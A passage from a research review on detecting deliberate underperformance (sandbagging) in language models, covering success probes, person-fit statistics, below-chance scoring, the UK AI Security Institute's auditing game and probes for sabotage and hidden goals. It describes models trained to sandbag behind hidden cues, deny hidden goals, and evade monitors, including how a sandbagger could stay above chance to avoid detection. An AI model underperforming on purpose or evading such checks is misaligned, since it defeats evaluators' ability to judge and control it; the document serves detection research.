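The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so one harmful sentence barely changes the score when the prompt has hundreds of thousands of harmless words. The redesigned probe uses the highest score from any short stretch of text. Running Gemini 2.5 Flash only on the 8% of cases where this probe's score was inconclusive gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The uncertainty in the errors is large enough that their ordering could be due to chance.

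These systems show that probes can work as a first filter at scale. A misuse probe can settle cases at both extremes and pass on the middle, but a difficulty probe would have to pass on the cases at one extreme, where failure is most likely. A difficulty probe could also be combined with a stakes probe, because Park and colleagues' formula needs both a chance of error and an estimate of harm. The stakes probe might supply the estimate of harm, which would keep reviewers from spending time on hard puzzles where a wrong answer does no damage.

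### Training oversight on easy tasks

Probes and monitors learn from labelled examples, and people can label easy tasks more reliably than hard ones. An overseer may therefore have to train a detector on easy tasks and rely on it for hard ones. Whether this works is part of a wider question that researchers call *easy-to-hard generalisation*.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two encouraging early results, both from 2024. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues found that models that write answers did not always generalize from easy questions to hard ones, but that reward models, which score answers, could. The second result is more relevant to oversight, since scoring an answer is closer to what a reviewer does.

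Kordi and colleagues' own results are less favourable. They used the answers of thousands of models to sort six question sets by difficulty, divided each set into ten equal groups, and trained models on one group at a time. The benefits shrank as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew, and when the gap was large, training sometimes left a model worse than before. They suspect that earlier studies disagreed partly because many relied on human ideas of difficulty, which often had little to do with how hard questions were for models. For example, the number of reasoning steps in a problem correlated 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

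The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy problems improved results on hard ones with every method tested except plain imitation, and that a form of reinforcement learning worked best. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on easier problems did not generalise to harder ones, while those trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones.

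All three re-examinations measure how well models answer questions, not how well detectors find errors. Gulati and Wunder provide a more direct test by fitting probes to one dataset and testing them on another, using GSM8K and the much harder MATH. On GSM8K, probes fitted to MATH had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.07 lower than probes fitted to GSM8K. The loss was larger, 0.11 to 0.27, when probes fitted to GSM8K were tested on MATH. The two setups also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. On MATH, each model's own verdict ranked errors better than the probe fitted to GSM8K, so the verdict is the safer choice for an overseer with labels only for easy cases.

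## Whether the signal can reveal deliberate underperformance

An overseer who sends hard cases to a reviewer assumes that the model is trying to solve them. That assumption is risky in tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, because a low score can lead a developer to release a model with fewer safeguards. If a model failed many tasks that its activations represented as easy, the overseer would have reason to suspect that it was failing on purpose.

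Using the difficulty signal to detect deliberate underperformance is still untested. Related tests that use only a model's answers detect some kinds of deliberate underperformance, and probes for deception have given mixed results. Briefly training a model on the task has restored hidden abilities more reliably, but it often can't show whether the model was hiding them on purpose.

### Inability, poor elicitation and sandbagging

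A model may score badly because it lacks the ability, because the evaluators failed to bring the ability out, or because it is sandbagging. Suppose a model fails a hacking exercise. If it doesn't know the technique, changing the prompt won't help. If it knows the technique but has a faulty tool or too small a reasoning budget, a better set-up will raise its score. A sandbagging model knows the technique and has everything it needs, but fails deliberately.

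Sandbagging can happen without a plan. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers could cause it by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous ability. As stand-ins, most experiments use models that researchers have told or trained to underperform.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that nobody can observe a model's true ability, so detecting deliberate underperformance has to be indirect. One approach is to compare a model's answers in different settings. *Propensities Please* (2026) first asks each model questions with no sign of a dangerous-capability test, then repeats the ones it got right with a note saying they are part of such a test. Ignorance can't explain failures the second time, but chance can, because a model that solves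 a question 80% of the time will fail one repeat in five. Evaluators who use this design therefore also need a repeat without the note.

### Counting unexpected failures

A success probe offers another baseline. It gives each item a predicted chance of success, p, and the overseer compares the model's failures with the number that the predictions imply:

expected failures = Σ (1 − p)

standard deviation = √(Σ p × (1 − p))

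Suppose a test has 100 independent items, each with a predicted success probability of 0.8. The model should fail about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4. If it fails 45, the excess is more than six standard deviations. Luck alone would produce a result like that less than once in ten million tests, so the extra failures need another explanation.

A model can fail about as many items as expected overall while failing far too many easy ones. Suppose a test has 50 easy items, each with a predicted success probability of 0.95, and 50 hard items, each with a probability of 0.4. The expected number of failures is 2.5 on the easy items and 30 on the hard ones. A model that fails 15 easy items and 18 hard ones has 33 failures in total, close to the expected 32.5, but its failures on the easy items are about eight standard deviations above the expected number.

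A single unexpected failure is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance. If a test has 1,000 items, each with a predicted success probability of 0.95, an honest model will fail about 50 of them.

### What the test assumes

Above all, the predictions must come from answers given at full effort, and they must still apply to the test in question. If the model was already sandbagging when researchers collected those answers, the probe would learn to predict failure, and 45 failures would look normal. Researchers could instead train the probe on harmless subjects, where the model has less reason to underperform, but they would have to rely on it for a different subject. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that success probes don't always transfer well even between two sets of mathematics problems. The model's settings when the answers are collected must also match those used in the test.

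A sandbagging model can't corrupt labels of human difficulty, because they come from people. But human difficulty is only a moderate guide to which tasks models fail, so many genuine failures would look suspicious. For example, most of the models that Wunderlich tested would look suspicious for failing the car-wash question, which people find easy.

Modest prediction errors can also undermine the test. If the true success rate in the first example is 0.6 instead of 0.8, an honest model will fail about 40 items, so 45 failures would not be unusual. The test also requires the items to be independent. Suppose they come in ten groups of ten, and the model either solves or fails every item in a group. The expected number of failures is still 20, but the standard deviation rises from 4 to 12.6, so 45 failures is only about two standard deviations above the expected number. Wrong answer keys, faulty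 tools and changes to the prompt can also cause failures on easy items.

A model that is about to fail on purpose may have different activations before it answers, and nobody knows how a success probe would respond. If the predicted chance of success stayed high, the failures would stand out, but if it dropped, there would be no mismatch between prediction and performance to notice. An overseer could avoid this problem by probing a trusted model as it reads the same questions, because the suspect model has no influence over the trusted model's activations. One model's activations often predict another model's success almost as well as that other model's own activations do.

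Even a real mismatch between activations and output doesn't prove that a model underperformed deliberately, because unintentional errors can also produce one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one task, a probe recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong, about 37 times the chance rate. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can also recover the right result when a model gets a sum wrong, though the probes may have learned to do the arithmetic themselves from the numbers in the question.

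No published study appears to have tried to detect sandbagging by comparing a model's failures with the predictions of a success or difficulty probe. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) observes that research has concentrated on visible behaviour and on recovering hidden abilities. The experiment looks feasible, because researchers have already built models that underperform unless the prompt contains a hidden cue. They could fit a success probe to answers given with the cue, apply it to a test without the cue, and count how many more questions the model fails than the probe predicts. They would also need honest models with low scores to measure how often this method raises a false alarm.

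### Person-fit and ability shift

The closest published method looks for improbable patterns in a model's answers and doesn't use activations. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT models to the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. These IRT models give each item a difficulty and a discrimination, and the discrimination sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability.

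A person-fit statistic measures how plausible all of a test-taker's results are together, given the ability that IRT estimates. In its standard form:

l = Σ ln(probability of the observed result)

person-fit = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

Suppose two test-takers take a test with five easy items and five hard ones. At their estimated ability, the chance of passing is 0.9 on each easy item and 0.1 on each hard one. The first passes all the easy items and fails all the hard ones, while the second passes three easy items and two hard ones. Both score five out of ten, but the log-likelihood l is −1.05 for the first and −9.84 for the second. The expected l is −3.25 and its standard deviation is 2.08, so person-fit is 1.1 for the first test-taker and −3.2 for the second. The second value is low because that test-taker failed two easy items and passed two hard ones.

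Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistic on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark where a model passes an item by refusing. System prompts told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The models therefore hid their usual behaviour by refusing more often, rather than by failing tasks they could do. The researchers flagged any run with a person-fit of −0.87 or lower. Of 171 genuine models, 10% also fell below this threshold.

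| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person-fit works well when the change is selective, because the model's answers no longer fit any single level of caution. It works less well when a model becomes more cautious on every request, because the answers then mostly resemble those of a stricter model. A 10% false-positive rate is also high if sandbagging is rare. An auditor who checked 1,000 honest models and 10 selective sandbaggers would flag about 100 of the honest models and 9 of the sandbaggers.

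The ability-shift test is better at catching uniform changes. It estimates ability from 40 items and compares the result with an earlier estimate for the same model. Caution on every request moved the estimate by a median of 1.69 on the IRT scale, while selective caution moved it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The test flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

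But the ability-shift test needs an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally. If the model has always underperformed, there is no shift to find. An ordinary update can also change a model's behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one hosted model's results changed on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark within two months, when random variation would explain changes on about 2%. They also caution that their models, which were following a prompt, may have been easier to catch than a model that varies its answers strategically.

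Some evidence suggests that forced underperformance leaves a similar pattern on tests of ability. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to score at chosen lower levels and compared it with a naturally weaker model. When both had the same accuracy on multiple-choice questions, the trained model got more easy questions wrong and more hard ones right than the weaker model did. The correlation between a question's difficulty and a correct answer was −0.35 for the trained model and −0.60 for the weaker one.

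The trained model also favoured one answer letter, choosing it 46% of the time, compared with 27% for the weaker model. When its scores were lowest, up to 97% of its new errors were on a single letter. But on tasks that involved calling software tools, its errors closely resembled the weaker model's. The underperformance is therefore easier to see in some test formats than in others.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses a model's whole series of scores from successive evaluations to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. The test is so far only theoretical.

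### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists can use multiple-choice questions to test for faked impairment without estimating the person's ability. Someone who knows nothing will score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. On 50 questions with two options each, guessing gives 25 right answers on average, and a score of 15 or lower occurs by luck only about once in 300 tests. Such low scores are strong evidence of faking, but they are rare even among people who are faking.

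In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the method on three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects after being told to underperform deliberately. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below the 10% expected by chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

The method failed for different reasons in different models. Qwen and Phi largely did not follow the instruction. Llama followed it, but by favouring certain positions in the list, choosing option E 32% of the time and F 26%. In physics, this made Llama 33 percentage points more accurate on questions where E was the right answer.

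Two of the models could avoid right answers when the instruction was specific. When told to pick the least likely option, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and Phi scored 3.0%. When told to "deliberately underperform", they evidently didn't work out the right answer and choose another.

In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated the options so that different answers appeared at each letter. Llama still chose E about half the time. This suggests an easy alternative test of how evenly a model spreads its answers over the letters. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, Llama's score dropped from 0.97 to 0.68 when it was told to underperform. However, the pattern appeared in only one model, and individual answers often changed with the rotation, so the main test planned in advance was inconclusive. Cacioli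 also notes that the false-positive rate is unknown.

Larger models can score far below chance. Gan and colleagues asked two leading models to answer four-option questions (chance accuracy 25%) at a given fraction of their ability.

| Requested share of normal performance | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
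| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 20% (30% for Gemini) | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A score of 1.2% is possible only if a model recognises nearly all the right answers, so the clinical reasoning applies here. But both models were following an open request, and they scored far from the requested level. A model hiding an ability would have good reason to keep its score above chance, where this test can't detect it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

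Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested detection methods in a contest. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden cue, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag, though two had harmless quirks, such as occasionally switching languages.

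In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
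| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas guessing would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team recommended only Cedar for release.

Some of the mistakes came from wrong expectations of a model. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model that looked much larger than it was, and the blue team suspected it partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. In another case, the small trusted model used for comparison scored 97% at noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. Some much larger models scored lower, so honest models could look as if they were holding back. A success probe that overestimated a model's ability would cause the same kind of false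 alarm.

The deception probes did better than the other first-phase methods, but not consistently. The blue team trained them on activations from models told to pretend to be honest or dishonest while making true or false statements. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, but in later analysis they fell when the hidden cue was present. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for whether Cedar's answers were right, so the probes were not simply detecting errors.

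But harmless quirks triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak, and the probes did not register more deception in Oak when it was sandbagging. In noughts and crosses, Cedar's probe scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. After the game, the researchers trained probes on examples of sandbagging, but these were about as useful as the deception probes and also missed Oak.

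Training can also teach a model to mislead detectors, so finding no deliberate underperformance is weaker evidence that there is none when someone may have trained the model to evade detection.

### Restoring performance with one demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single example of a stronger model solving a task. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been sandbagging, which is how the team caught it. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, but Taylor and colleagues later did, and Oak improved by about 35 percentage points. One demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model.

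Training was less useful for detection because some honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. The small trusted model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning puzzles. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the best test score, which would make random variation look like improvement. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could repeat the demonstrated game.

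The size of a model's improvement from training doesn't show how much ability it was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its hidden cue, so most of the training gain probably came from learning or better elicitation.

The demonstration usually has to come from the task being tested. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its score there. An evaluator who doesn't know which ability a model is hiding would therefore have to train it on every task of interest. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct demonstration to train on.

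The false alarms don't matter much to an evaluator who mainly needs to know what a model can do, because training removes both sandbagging and poor elicitation. The score after training is a better estimate of the risk. Taylor and colleagues recommend training for now, but they warn that their models' performance may be easier to restore than that of models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal. Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and only one blue team took part.

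*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes another use of training, teaching models to report behaviours they have learned. When the researchers tried it on Cedar and Oak, both models made more claims of sandbagging than the baseline. But the researchers had no benign model of the same kind for comparison, and they don't conclude that the method detected sandbagging.

### Probes for sabotage and hidden goals

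In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues introduced better probes in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model makes a statement it has reason to believe is false, and used them to train both simple probes and more complex ones that combine activations from many layers and words.

The researchers tested the probes on agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything improper and the answer "No", then applied the probe. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless steps. Under that limit, the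 best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor using Kimi K3 did.

These results are about sabotage, in which an agent does something it shouldn't. Sandbagging may leave fewer signs for such probes to detect, because a model can fail to find a security flaw without saying anything false.

Another experiment is closer to sandbagging. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions on which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a hint that sometimes made it switch. The best probes could usually detect whether the model's answer after the hint differed from its earlier one, and were almost perfect on most of the larger models. This suggests that activations can reveal when a model gives an answer it doesn't believe. But the models were responding to a hint, not trying to lower their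 scores.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. For five of them, the probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997. For a model called "math-sandbagger", the AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suggest that, without the example, the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. An overseer who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is would have no such example to include.

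Other methods that use activations don't depend on false statements. Haselhorst and colleagues train a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They look for prompts where the two models' activations still differ, because the suspect may be doing something unusual there. They report that this can reveal sandbagging, but they tested only one sandbagging model. The method also doesn't estimate how well the suspect model could have done.

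### Findings in system cards

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' abilities and safety test results, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false.

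Anthropic's finding is reassuring only to the extent that its monitoring would have caught sandbagging. In the auditing game, a team looking for sandbagging read Cedar's transcripts and found nothing suspicious. Similarly, a clarification added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication says that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.
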